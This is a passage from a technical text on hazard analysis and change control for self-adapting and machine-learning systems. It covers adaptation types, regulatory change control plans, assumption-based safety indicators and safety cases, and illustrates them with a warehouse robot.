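| III: options that can be judged only at runtime | The system is reasonably safe on the evidence so far; the runtime test is suitable; the managing system rejects options that fail it, switches safely and responds to warning signs | Test results for each new option, and continuing data from safety indicators |

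Diemert and Weber illustrate the four types with a water heater, which is hazardous if the water leaving it stays above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. The managing system tunes the heater's controller so that the water reaches a new target temperature within a minute. The tuning could belong to any of the types, depending on the design.

Suppose the heater has an independent monitor that closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds if the water gets too hot. The tuning is then Type 0, because even bad tuning cannot cause the hazard. Engineers still have to show that the monitor is reliable and that the tuning cannot affect it. That would be hard to show if, for example, the monitor and the managing system shared a processor.

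Without the monitor, engineers could prepare ten controller settings and show by analysis and simulation that none of them ever overheats the water. This is Type I. The list can be infinite, such as every value within a range, as long as the argument covers all of it. "All conditions" means all conditions in the ODD, so the argument doesn't cover conditions the ODD omits. For example, the warehouse robot's ODD omits the colour of the light, so a setting tested throughout that ODD could still fail under bluish lamps.

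In a Type II design, each of the ten settings is safe only for certain kinds of incoming water. The heater starts with a cautious setting that suits a wide range. Another setting heats aggressively and is safe only if the incoming water is colder than 2 °C and flows fast. The managing system switches to this setting once a statistical analysis of data collected over an extended period gives high confidence that these conditions hold. It also records the conditions, because the heater's safety now depends on them. In the 2022 paper, each change could only make the conditions stricter, so a heater that had adapted to a northern winter could not have returned to its earlier setting in spring. In the 2023 paper, a system can return to an earlier setting if the conditions for that setting hold.

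For Type III, Diemert and Weber replace the controller with a neural network, and the managing system changes its weights and number of layers. Nobody could list all the possible networks in advance. The managing system tests each candidate in a set of simulations and installs it if it passes. It then tracks how long the water stays within 5% of the 90 °C limit, and resets the controller if the total exceeds, for example, 60 seconds in an hour. This would catch a network that often lets the water get too hot, but it could miss a sudden overshoot, because the water becomes a hazard after only a little over 2 seconds above the limit.

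The use of machine learning does not determine the type. A heater that learned which of ten proven settings to use would still be Type I, because a poor choice could only make it slower or less efficient. Learning leads to Type III when it produces settings that nobody has examined.

### Analysing the part that makes the changes

A managing system is usually complex software that can have faults of its own. It can cause a hazard without acting directly on the outside world, by giving the managed system the wrong settings. Diemert and Weber found that most earlier methods of hazard analysis for self-adaptive systems overlooked this. Analysts studied the managed system and assumed that the managing system would make its changes correctly.

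Their version of STPA applies when the managing system has a common design in which a monitor collects data, an analyser decides whether a change is needed, a planner chooses one, and an executor carries it out. All four use the same store of knowledge. In STPA's terms, the components are controllers and the knowledge is their process model, so analysts can look for unsafe control actions in each component. In the heater, for example, the monitor may be late in updating the recorded flow of incoming water. The analyser then works from old data, and the heater may get a setting that is wrong for the current flow.

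The type of adaptation determines what else to look for:

- With Type 0, analysts look for side effects. Software that collects data for the managing system could send so many requests that a safety-critical controller runs short of processor time.
- With Type I, they ask how an option outside the approved list could get through, perhaps because the stored list is corrupt.
- With Type II, they add late, missing or wrong information about the conditions that make an option safe.
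- With Type III, they also consider a fail-safe setting that comes too late or not at all, and goals that are out of date or conflict.

In one scenario, a wireless sensor network alerts security staff to incidents. Radio interference prevents some sensors from sending their data. The planner looks for a new network configuration, but its goals conflict and no configuration satisfies them all, so it does nothing. An incident then occurs, and the staff receive no alert.

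The warehouse robot's managing system consists largely of the engineers who collect images, retrain the network and release it. Diemert and Weber's definition covers systems that adapt with little or no human help, so it excludes quarterly retraining, but analysts can examine the engineers' work in the same way. Suppose the engineers save effort by labelling only the images on which the network had low confidence, which is common and usually sensible. The network misclassifies people in yellow vests with high confidence, so the engineers would never label those images and could retrain the network for years without correcting the fault. An analysis of the robot alone would not reveal this flaw in the retraining process.

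### What the three applications tested

Diemert and Weber applied their method to the heater and to two published examples of self-adaptive systems, the sensor network and an unmanned underwater vehicle. They classified the heater as Type II and the other two as Type III. They found 8 unsafe control actions and wrote 12 loss scenarios for the heater, found 29 and wrote 33 for the sensor network, and found 45 and wrote 60 for the underwater vehicle. So many scenarios were possible that they wrote only one or two for each unsafe control action, so the scenario counts mostly reflect where they chose to stop.

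These applications tested only whether the method can be applied to such systems. Diemert and Weber did not test whether it is repeatable, which would require several analysts to work independently on the same system, or whether it is effective, which could be tested by giving one group ordinary STPA and another the extended version. They conclude that a preliminary evaluation suggests the method is both repeatable and effective. This goes too far, since they also concede that different analysts might get widely different results and that the extension might be no improvement on ordinary STPA. The four types are useful mainly because they make engineers state when and how they will show that a change is safe, a benefit that doesn't depend on the extended method finding more hazards.

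### Sorting four cases

Three questions are enough to classify most changes:

1. Can the change affect a safety function? If not, it is Type 0.
2. If it can, did engineers define all the options before service? If not, it is Type III.
3. If they did, is every option safe throughout the ODD? If so, it is Type I. If some are safe only under narrower conditions, it is Type II.

It also helps to know who can make the change. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes between executing a decision and having "revision authority", the permission to change how the decision is made.

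A frozen detector makes decisions many times a second, but nobody changes how it makes them. It therefore has no adaptation to classify, and only changes elsewhere, such as new lamps or a larger fleet, can call for a new analysis of the robot. Engineers should check that everything affecting the detector's decisions is frozen too. If a site manager can adjust the confidence score at which the robot treats an object as a person, the robot's behaviour can change even though the network's weights do not.

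A detector that engineers retrain every quarter is closest to Type III, because next quarter's weights do not exist when the robot enters service. The engineers can spend days testing each new network in a laboratory, but the robot's safety still depends on the quality of that test, because nobody has shown in advance that all the possible networks are safe.

An independent safeguard could make the retraining Type 0, but only for some hazards. Suppose a separate circuit stops the robot whenever the laser scanner detects anything within braking distance, however the network classifies it. A retrained network could not then make the robot hit an object that the scanner detects. But the circuit cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot would still rely on the network to slow down near people. A new network might also falsely detect people and stop the fleet, and downtime is one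 of Negri's three losses. It therefore makes sense to classify a change separately for each hazard.

A controller that learns in service is Type III if it changes its own weights, and it then has to be tested during operation. If 40 robots each learned something different every day, and each had to pass the 50,000 scenarios in Negri's requirement, the company would have to run two million tests a night. The company could avoid this many tests by restricting what the robots learn. For example, a robot that learned only which of several approved following distances suits each aisle would be Type I or II.

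The language-model planner is the most difficult case if its supplier can update it. It is Type III under the three questions, but the warehouse company may be unable to provide the evidence that Type III requires. The supplier has revision authority, and a new version may be in use before anyone at the warehouse has tested it or heard of it. The company could insist on a contract that fixes the version and gives notice of updates, and then treat each update like a retrained detector.

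The company can also put a fixed filter between the planner and the robot that accepts only certain commands in certain states. Updates to the planner are then Type 0 for every hazard the filter prevents. But a filter that checks one command at a time would still let through a dangerous sequence of individually harmless commands.

A language model can also be part of the managing system. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on this and describes early work that uses language models as analysers and planners. If the model only chooses from a list of settings that engineers have proved safe, and other software rejects anything not on the list, the adaptation is still Type I. If the model writes new settings, the adaptation is Type III.

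### Freezing the model or narrowing the ODD

A company can avoid most of this work by freezing the AI component. Test results for a frozen model stay relevant, and the people around it have time to learn how it behaves. But its surroundings continue to change, as they did in Negri's lighting scenario. Freezing a model also preserves its known faults. Once someone has discovered that the network does not recognise people in yellow vests, a company that changes neither the network nor the vests is accepting the hazard.

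Narrowing the ODD reduces the variety of situations a frozen model must handle. Diemert and Weber give the example of a robot that delivers parcels along city sidewalks. Its operator could restrict it to fair weather and to selected streets with uniform sidewalks. This would make the robot safer but much less useful, and the selected streets could still change. If the city painted some sidewalk edges red to mark no-stopping zones, the robot might no longer detect them.

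A narrower ODD also helps only if it restricts the relevant condition. The warehouse robot's ODD could specify a much smaller range of brightness and still allow lamps of the wrong colour. The robot must also be able to detect that it has left the ODD and have a safe way to respond.

Whether to freeze the network or retrain it depends largely on how much control the owner has over the surroundings. A warehouse company can use only 4,000-kelvin lamps throughout the building and issue vests in a colour that the network recognises. Both measures probably cost less than retraining, and neither requires a managing system with faults of its own. It therefore seems best to freeze the network and control the building first, and to retrain only if that fails. Waymo does not control the weather, the power supply or other drivers in San Francisco. If it froze its robotaxis' software for long, it would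 probably have to tolerate more errors or withdraw from parts of the city.

Designers can also compromise between freezing everything and letting everything change. Tan, writing about systems software such as databases, suggests designing a system so that the decisions that need to change fastest are the easiest to revise. In the warehouse robot, engineers could add an adjustment for the colour of the light before the images reach the network. If they tested the network over the adjustment's whole range, the adjustment would be Type I, and they could leave the weights alone for longer.

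A simple safeguard may be better than any of these options. Diemert and Weber say that for a real water heater they would probably recommend the independent monitor. They left it out of the other versions because it would have made their example too easy.

### How American and European law draw the line

Regulators have reached a similar answer about which changes need a new review. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software, this could mean a new application every time the manufacturer retrains a model. Since December 2022, a federal law has allowed the manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes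 described in it without applying again.

The latest guidance for AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan with three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, mentions that a plan includes retraining triggers and acceptance criteria. In a presentation on these plans, FDA says that suitable changes are specific, can be verified and validated, keep the device within its intended use, and maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness. A change described only as "retrain the model as needed" would not be specific enough.

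Under the previous edition of the guidance, from December 2024, a manufacturer should first check whether the authorised plan describes the change and whether it has followed the plan's methods. If both are true, the manufacturer documents the change and goes ahead. If the plan describes the change but the manufacturer has not followed the methods, it will probably need a new application. If the plan does not describe the change, the ordinary rules apply. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device.

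The 2024 edition covers changes made manually by engineers and automatically by software. In both cases FDA can authorise retraining a model before the new version exists, because it reviews the method the manufacturer will use to judge that version. Diemert and Weber's Type III similarly requires engineers to show before service that their later test will be suitable. The approach may spread beyond AI, since FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes final guidance on change control plans for medical devices generally.

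The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system can itself become the provider and take on all the provider's duties.

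The European rule relies more on the provider's own judgement. FDA reviews a change control plan before authorising it, whereas the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. In those cases, the system can go on the market without anyone outside the provider having examined the list of pre-determined changes.

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

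Both rules cover only changes to the product. Replacing the lamps in a warehouse would therefore trigger neither rule, even if the robot then made several times as many errors. Regulators have separate rules for monitoring products after sale, but a company that checks only for changes to its product could miss a more important change in the place where the product is used.

### A change control plan for a retrained network

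A company could use the same kind of plan for the warehouse robot, whether or not a regulator required it. Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* describes one of FDA's examples, in which a manufacturer wants to retrain a patient monitor's software to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer may do so if the new version's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, is no more than a stated margin below the old version's. The warehouse robot has a similar trade-off between stopping unnecessarily and failing to detect people.

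The figures in the following plan are illustrative, apart from the 98% detection rate over 50,000 scenarios, which is Negri's.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights for the same network, trained on data from the same sensors. Confidence thresholds, object classes and speed limits stay the same. |
| Test | 50,000 scenarios that the training team has never seen, including 2,000 for each of ten groups, such as people who are kneeling or wearing yellow vests. Replays of past stops. A timing test in a crowded scene. |
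| Threshold | At least 98% detection overall, and no more than 29 misses in any group. No restart with a person within 1 m. A response no slower than the originally approved network's. |
| Rollback | Four robots use the new network for a week. If they make eight late stops between them, they go back to the previous network at a reduced speed. |

A new camera, a higher top speed or a different kind of building is outside the permitted change and needs a new hazard analysis. A change to the confidence thresholds is also outside it, because they determine when the robot starts moving again after a stop. A more confident network could make the robot restart sooner even if the thresholds stay the same, so the replays check for this.

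Each group needs its own limit because an overall average can hide a serious fault. Suppose only 500 of the 50,000 scenarios showed people kneeling, and a network detected 99% of people in every group. If it later missed every kneeling person, it would still score just over 98% overall and would pass if there were no limit for each group.

With 2,000 scenarios in a group, a limit of 29 misses separates good networks from bad ones fairly well. A network that misses 2% of people would average 40 misses and pass by luck about 4% of the time, while one that misses 1% would pass about 98% of the time. But a network has to pass in all ten groups, so roughly one in five networks with a 1% miss rate would fail in at least one group.

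After such a failure, the engineers will be tempted to retrain and retest until a network passes, which would defeat the purpose of the test. If they made ten attempts with networks that each missed 2% of people in one group, the chance that at least one would pass in that group could be about a third. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test scenarios. FDA also recommends that test data be independent of training data and generally come from different sites.

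The timing rule compares each release with the originally approved network because small delays add up. If each release could be 5 milliseconds slower than the one before, four releases could add 20 milliseconds, during which the robot travels another 4 cm at full speed. FDA takes a similar precaution when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must use that device as it was before any changes under the plan.

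The trial on four robots needs a warning sign that does not depend on the new network, because the network's output does not show the people it has missed. The plan could count a "late stop" whenever the laser scanner measures an object within braking distance while the robot is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. Suppose each robot makes one late stop per 200 hours on average with the current network. Four robots working around the clock for a week would then make three or four. If the plan treated eight late stops as a warning, an equally good network would reach that number only about 2% of the time, and a network that tripled the rate would reach it about four times in five. If the new network only doubled the rate, the trial would miss the problem more often than not, so the company would need more robots or more time to detect a smaller decline.

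Going back to the previous network may also be unsafe. The engineers may have retrained it because new lamps had made it inaccurate, and the lamps will still be there after the rollback. The rollback should therefore meet Diemert and Weber's condition for returning to an earlier setting, which is that the circumstances in which it was safe still hold. If they do not, the robots need an additional restriction, such as a top speed of 0.5 m/s, until the engineers have a better network or the warehouse has changed its lamps. Each robot should be parked when its network is switched.

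## Recording assumptions and redoing the analysis when one fails

A change control plan doesn't help when a maintenance crew fits bluer lamps or pickers stop looking before they step into an aisle. To notice such changes, a team has to know what its hazard analysis assumed, and someone has to check periodically whether those assumptions still hold.

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, set this out as a procedure. It derives leading indicators from the assumptions behind one particular system, and these should show when an assumption has become dangerously weak as well as when it has failed. The procedure draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army. Companies had mostly looked for indicators that would suit a whole industry, such as maintenance backlogs, and had made little progress after decades of effort.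 Collecting more data had not helped either. Just before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was gathering 600 metrics a month, and none of them helped to predict it. Leveson (2026) adds the condition that the hazard analysis method must be able to reveal the assumptions behind the system.

### Finding the assumptions

Leveson's main example is TCAS, the device that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers required it to work for two aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that airliners fly at up to 600. They also required it to handle 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, because they assumed that traffic might become that dense by 1990 and would get no denser for the next 20 years. This second assumption has an end date, which is unusual and makes the next check easy to schedule.

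Safeguards also depend on assumptions. Pilots can use a switch to suppress the climb and descend instructions from TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system, because these would be distracting during takeoff or on approach to parallel runways. The designers assumed that pilots would suppress the instructions only at those times, so someone has to check how pilots actually use the switch.

In the warehouse robot's case, each step of STPA takes something different for granted:

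- The constraint that the robot stays further from any person than its braking distance relies on a figure for that distance, and so on a dry floor and a load below some weight.
- Every arrow in the control structure assumes that a message arrives and that somebody uses it. The operator's logs are no help if the operator doesn't read them.
- The unsafe control action "stop given too late" relies on a figure for how late is too late, which depends on the robot's top speed.
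- Every loss scenario that the analysts marked as solved assumes that the remedy works. Every scenario they dismissed assumes that their reason for dismissing it still holds.

Assumptions about organisations, like those about lamps, can fail unnoticed. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and the ground controller gave conflicting instructions. The air traffic system depended on the assumptions that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, and that airlines trained them to do so. Leveson reports that the Swiss control centre had for some time not been keeping two controllers on duty at night. The airline's training had not matched the third assumption for a long time. Either nobody was responsible for checking the training, or whoever was responsible was not doing it.

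A checklist can help analysts record assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. In *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) ask whether each command and each piece of feedback is available when needed, arrives in time, and is accurate. They also ask who has the authority to issue or override it, and within what boundaries its user can rely on it. The analysts write each answer as a sentence beginning "[Stakeholder] assumes that".

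The question about boundaries might have revealed the lighting problem. An engineer could have answered that the motion controller can rely on the network's world state "in light like that of the training images", which covers colour even if the engineer was thinking only of brightness.

### Choosing what to check

A thorough team will record more assumptions than it can monitor. Teams usually shorten the list by estimating how likely each assumption is to fail and dropping the unlikely ones. Leveson objects that these estimates are often badly wrong for new technology. The estimate for a dangerous battery event on the Boeing 787 was one in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

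She would ask instead whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that it could plausibly fail at some point in the system's life. Analysts then look for how it could fail. It's hard to estimate the probability that the lamps will change colour within five years, but easy to see how that could happen if a supplier discontinued the old lamp.

Leveson concedes that plausibility could be called a stand-in for likelihood, and the objection is stronger than she allows. She wants two categories, possible and impossible, but she is judging likelihood when she treats a meteorite hitting an aircraft as impossible "for practical reasons". Two categories also give little help in setting priorities in a warehouse, where almost any assumption could plausibly fail. She suggests ranking by the severity of the hazard, but the failure of most assumptions worth watching there would lead to the same loss,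 an injured worker.

A reasonable compromise would be to list assumptions based on their vulnerability and schedule checks based on a rough estimate of how likely each one is to fail. If an estimate is too low, the assumption is then checked late rather than never.

Many assumptions need no continuous monitoring. Leveson and colleagues listed 250 risks when they analysed the safety organisation that NASA set up after Columbia, but NASA could deal with most of them through the organisation's design or by preparing a response. Leveson calls the first a shaping action and the second a hedging action. A warehouse company takes a shaping action when it stocks only 4,000-kelvin lamps, and a hedging action when it prepares a slow mode for its robots in case the wrong lamps get in.

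### Triggers, owners and the two failures at Bhopal

For each indicator, the team records which assumption it belongs to, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption has failed. Leveson wants the response planned in advance because people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their goals. She also suggests giving the checks to an independent group if the project's managers are under pressure to keep going.

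The plant at Bhopal had both an indicator and an audit before the gas disaster. Its tanks held methyl isocyanate, which the staff were supposed to keep cold. When somebody turned off the refrigeration, somebody also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. At the old setting, the alarm might have sounded constantly, which would have been correct because the assumption of cold storage was now false. Raising the setting must have seemed like a routine adjustment, but it removed the staff's early warning of rising temperatures.

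According to Leveson, the audit two years before the disaster noted that many safety devices, including alarms, the flare tower and the gas scrubber, were inadequate or did not work. It also described most of the practices that led directly to the release, among them leaking valves, faulty gauges, and cleaning filters without first sealing off the pipe. Union Carbide never made sure that anyone corrected them. A similar accident killed one person the year before the disaster, and the plant kept operating the same way.

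The two failures call for different precautions. A company can protect its thresholds by reviewing any change to them as strictly as a change to the equipment, and by not letting the people who lose production when an alarm sounds adjust that alarm alone. In a warehouse, staff might be tempted to loosen a threshold because robots in a dusty aisle keep reporting a noisy scanner. An audit finding needs a named person with a deadline and the authority to stop work. The people at Bhopal already had the information, so a better audit would not have been enough.

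The following table applies the procedure to the robot. The limits on response time come from Negri's requirements, and the remaining triggers are illustrative.

| Assumption | Signal and trigger | Owner | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light resembles that in the training images | Monthly colour reading in ten places; any above 4,500 kelvin | Building manager | Replace the lamps; cap speed at 0.5 m/s there until then |
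| The network recognises people as well as it did before service | 110 test cases a month; five or more errors | Safety engineer | Cap speed at 0.5 m/s everywhere; investigate and retrain |
| The fleet has no more than 20 robots | Purchase orders; any order for a 21st | Fleet manager | Repeat the crowded-scene timing test before the new robot starts |
| Stop commands come in time | Logged delays; over 5% above 100 ms in a week, or any above 150 ms | Software engineer | Remove robots from the zone until delays fall |
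| Pickers look before stepping in front of a robot | Steps into the braking distance per 1,000 encounters; twice the first month's rate | Shift supervisor and a workers' representative | Slow the robots in that aisle; ask the pickers why |
| The operator's emergency stop reaches the robot | A test stop at the start of each shift; any failure | Operator | Take that robot out of service |

The trigger for fleet size works before anything has gone wrong, because the company has to order a robot before running it. Leveson calls a trigger tied to a foreseeable change a signpost. The row about pickers is the weakest. A supervisor with a target for picked items has a reason not to do the count, so a workers' representative shares the job. The count may also miss people the network doesn't recognise, unless it uses the laser scanner's distances or separate cameras.

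### How many test cases reveal a decline

The trigger of five errors in 110 cases is calculated by assuming that the network's accuracy is either 98.2%, as it was before the lamps changed, or 91.7%, as it was three months later in Negri's scenario. The safety engineer wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the accuracy is 98.2%, and at most a 5% chance of missing the decline if it is 91.7%.

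In a sample of n cases, the measured accuracy varies around the true accuracy p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With the normal approximation, 5% of samples fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the true value, and another 5% fall as far above it. The two distributions are far enough apart when the gap between the accuracies equals 1.645 times the sum of the two standard deviations. Solving for n gives:

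n = [1.645 × (√(0.982 × 0.018) + √(0.917 × 0.083)) / (0.982 − 0.917)]² ≈ 107

The engineer needs about 110 cases, rounded up. The better network would make about two errors on them and the worse one about nine, so an alarm at five errors falls between the two. The normal approximation is rough for such small counts, but the exact binomial probabilities are close to it here, at 4.9% for a false alarm and 4.4% for a miss.

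With a monthly test, the engineer would get a false alarm about once every 20 months. If accuracy fell steadily over the three months, the test would have a 44% chance of catching the decline after one month and about a 90% chance of catching it within two.

Smaller declines take many more cases to detect. Distinguishing 98.2% from 97.2% takes about 2,400 cases, and distinguishing it from 98.0%, the limit in Negri's requirement, takes about 50,000, as many as in his whole test before service. A company can therefore expect to notice a serious decline in operation but not a slight breach of the requirement.

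Even 110 cases are hard to get, because each needs a label, meaning that somebody knows the right answer. A fleet of 40 robots makes over 100 million laser scans a day, none of them labelled. If a robot fails to recognise a person and nothing happens, its log looks the same as if nobody had been there. Accidents and near misses reveal errors, but they are rare and come too late. Labelling 110 scans in a row would not be enough, because a robot makes that many in under four seconds and they all show nearly the same scene.

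In medicine, routine care sometimes shows whether an algorithm was right, but it reveals some errors sooner than others. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including an algorithm meant to warn of sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. Doctors test the baby after a warning, so they soon discover false alarms, but a missed case comes to light only when the baby falls ill.

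The warehouse company can stage labelled cases. A tester wheels a dummy in working clothes past the robots, at different distances and in different aisles, and knows the right answer each time. At one pass a minute, 110 passes take less than two hours. Because the test happens in the real building, it includes the effect of the current lamps even if nobody thought to check them. It would still miss a problem with any clothing or posture the testers didn't try, and the network may not respond to a dummy exactly as it does to a person.

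### What trials of the approach have found

No trial has yet shown that assumption-based indicators prevent accidents. The best evidence of their practical use comes from a drinking water plant, where Dokas and colleagues tried EWaSAP, an extension of STPA for finding early warning signs. Leveson reports that it produced 43 signs, six of which the plant's staff already used. Management and staff thought 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. The method thus gave experienced operators new signs, but they did not adopt about two thirds of its output. El Badaoui and colleagues note that EWaSAP's developers acknowledge the large number of signs as a drawback.

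El Badaoui and colleagues applied their method to the whole British road system, where 1,633 people died in 2024. The method has four steps: list the stakeholders, model how they control and inform one another, list their assumptions, and monitor those assumptions. Its model comes from STPA, but the method doesn't require a finished STPA. They use audits and records to check assumptions that sensors can't measure, such as whether staff are still competent.

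They present 20 assumptions about emergency calls, hospital choice, roadworks and safety inspections, and propose indicators for four of them. One of the four is that crashed cars can call the emergency services automatically. Its indicator is the share of eligible crashes from which the call centre receives a usable message, and the centre's operations manager monitors it. The indicator is sensible, but the example omits the threshold that the method requires. The proposed responses are training for operators, new data collection software and audits of recorded calls, none of which would repair a car whose system did not call.

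Another indicator, the time taken to transfer patients between hospitals, relates to the assumption that badly injured people go straight to a major trauma centre. The share of patients who need a transfer would test this assumption more directly, because those patients went somewhere else first. El Badaoui and colleagues show that people can apply the procedure to a system with dozens of organisations, but they did not measure its effect on safety.

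There is also little reported experience of writing assumptions down. Leveson recorded the assumptions behind TCAS while taking part in its certification and says this took no unreasonable effort, but she calls her evidence anecdotal. Karanikas's *Documentation of assumptions and system vulnerability monitoring* (2018) is devoted to the subject and takes STPA as its case.

### Redoing only the affected part

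Once an assumption has failed and the prepared response is in force, the team has to find out what else in the analysis relied on that assumption. They can do this by following the links between STPA's outputs. In the lighting example, the world state that the network passes on depends on the failed assumption. The motion controller uses this world state for its commands to stop, slow down and resume. Unsafe versions of these commands lead to the robot moving at speed near people, and so to injury.

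Following the links also shows which parts of the analysis the team can keep. The constraint on speed near people still holds because it doesn't depend on the colour of the light. The hazards, the control structure and the list of unsafe control actions also stay the same. The team has to reopen the loss scenarios that involve perception, along with the test results from the old lamps. It should also check anything else that uses the camera.

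A larger fleet requires more work, because the robot's control structure shows only one robot. The team has to return to the second step, draw the other robots and whatever coordinates them, and then look for unsafe control actions and scenarios in the new diagram. If the company began storing lithium batteries on the shelves, a collision could start a fire, and the team would have to go back to the first step to add a hazard.

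Losses can change even if the equipment and building do not. Rismani and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as harm from AI systems, whereas they agree that a plane crash is harmful. If a company's workers came to see the robots' constant filming as a harm, the list of losses would need revision even though the robots behaved as before.

The general rule is to reopen the earliest step whose result is now false, then follow the links from it to find the later steps to redo. The links include only the dependencies that somebody noticed, so it seems prudent to re-examine a sample of the supposedly unaffected entries too, and to widen the search if any of them is wrong.

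If a hazard occurs that the engineers thought they had eliminated, Leveson calls for a much broader review, even if nobody is hurt, because the process that produced the analysis is also in doubt. If an accident or serious incident happens without warning from the indicators, she wants the team to ask whether the right indicator was missing, nobody checked it, or somebody checked it and nobody acted.

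Maintaining the links takes work. Leveson and Thomas say in the STPA handbook that engineers can easily maintain complete traceability, but Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, find it difficult. They note that many teams keep their analyses in Word or Excel and that links are often missing. They built a free tool that represents every loss, hazard and scenario as an object in a Python program and stores its links as references. A short script could then list everything that depends on a failed assumption, if someone had also entered the assumption as an object.

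Re-analysis normally begins under a management of change procedure, which a company uses to review a change before making it. Such procedures depend on somebody recognising the change. The American safety rule for chemical plants, for example, exempts a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the original design specification. A bluer lamp of the right brightness would pass as a replacement in kind if the specification mentioned only brightness. If the purchasing department has the list of assumptions, a buyer can see that the robots depend on 4,000-kelvin light and question the change before the lamps arrive.

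### Updating the safety case

Many companies present their safety work as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on a test, a proof or an inspection. The robot's safety case might claim that the robot stops in time for people, partly because the network detects 98% of them, and cite the test of 50,000 scenarios as evidence. When the lamps change, the test report is still in the safety case but no longer supports the claim about this building.

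In a dynamic safety case, software links the claims to data from operation so that a failed assumption doesn't go unnoticed. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work, using the example of a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. Engineers attach a monitor to each claim that relies on an assumption about sensors or control. If the monitor detects a violation, the software reopens the claim and attaches the log. Other claims have a confidence score, and the software reopens them if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95.

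After a change or a persistent alert, engineers collect the logs and reopened claims, then sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each claim includes an estimate of the effort needed to produce new evidence. Engineers use this estimate and the claim's importance for safety to decide what to redo first and whether to use a proof, a simulation or a manual review. Once they have the new evidence, they close the claim and raise its version number.

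So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that applies before the system enters service. In this part, software automatically rewrites sections of the argument when the results of one kind of formal analysis change. The runtime monitors and the later repair of the argument are still proposals. They would meet a need, because maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, costly and error-prone, according to the account the team cites. Existing methods for judging the impact of a change also tend to mark too much of the argument as affected.

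Automatic updating can wrongly confirm a claim when the model leaves out something that has changed. Formal verification covers every state of a mathematical model, but the model contains only what engineers put into it. If a model of the warehouse robot had no variable for the colour of the light, the software could rerun the proof after the new lamps were installed, get the same result and close the claim. A person still has to check that the model matches the building as it is now.

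The confidence score needs similar care. Researchers have proposed several mathematical ways to calculate one, but a score of 0.95 is only as reliable as the judgements used to produce it. Whatever method a company uses, it also has to decide what the robots may do while a claim is open. The prepared responses in the table of assumptions specify this. Without them, the robots could keep driving at full speed while the claim waits for review.

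### Duties after a product enters service

Several standards and laws already require manufacturers to keep checking safety once their products are in use. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any failure, for instance when a sensor cannot cope with some situation. It requires the manufacturer to set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, and to assess and deal with hazards found there. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, includes safety measures for AI components during operation as well as development.

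UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, comes closest to Leveson's procedure. It calls for a safety case and safety performance indicators tied to it. Each indicator has a threshold, and a measurement beyond the threshold is evidence that some claim in the safety case may be false. Collision counts alone would be poor indicators under this standard, because most claims can become false long before a collision.

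Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers of these systems will have to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. They will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them.

A company can't learn from any of these documents which assumptions its own product relies on. A provider that monitors only its software could meet many of the formal requirements and still not learn about the lamps, because the customer buys them. The provider would have to tell its customers what the robot depends on and get the readings from them.

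### Using language models to redo the analysis

Companies would repeat their analyses more often if doing so took less work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with only five components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Language models can produce lists of these in minutes, and several teams have tested how good the lists are.

Earlier results were poor. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that one evaluation found less than half of the output correct, another found about half correct, and a third team found the output unreliable without human intervention. These studies used models such as GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

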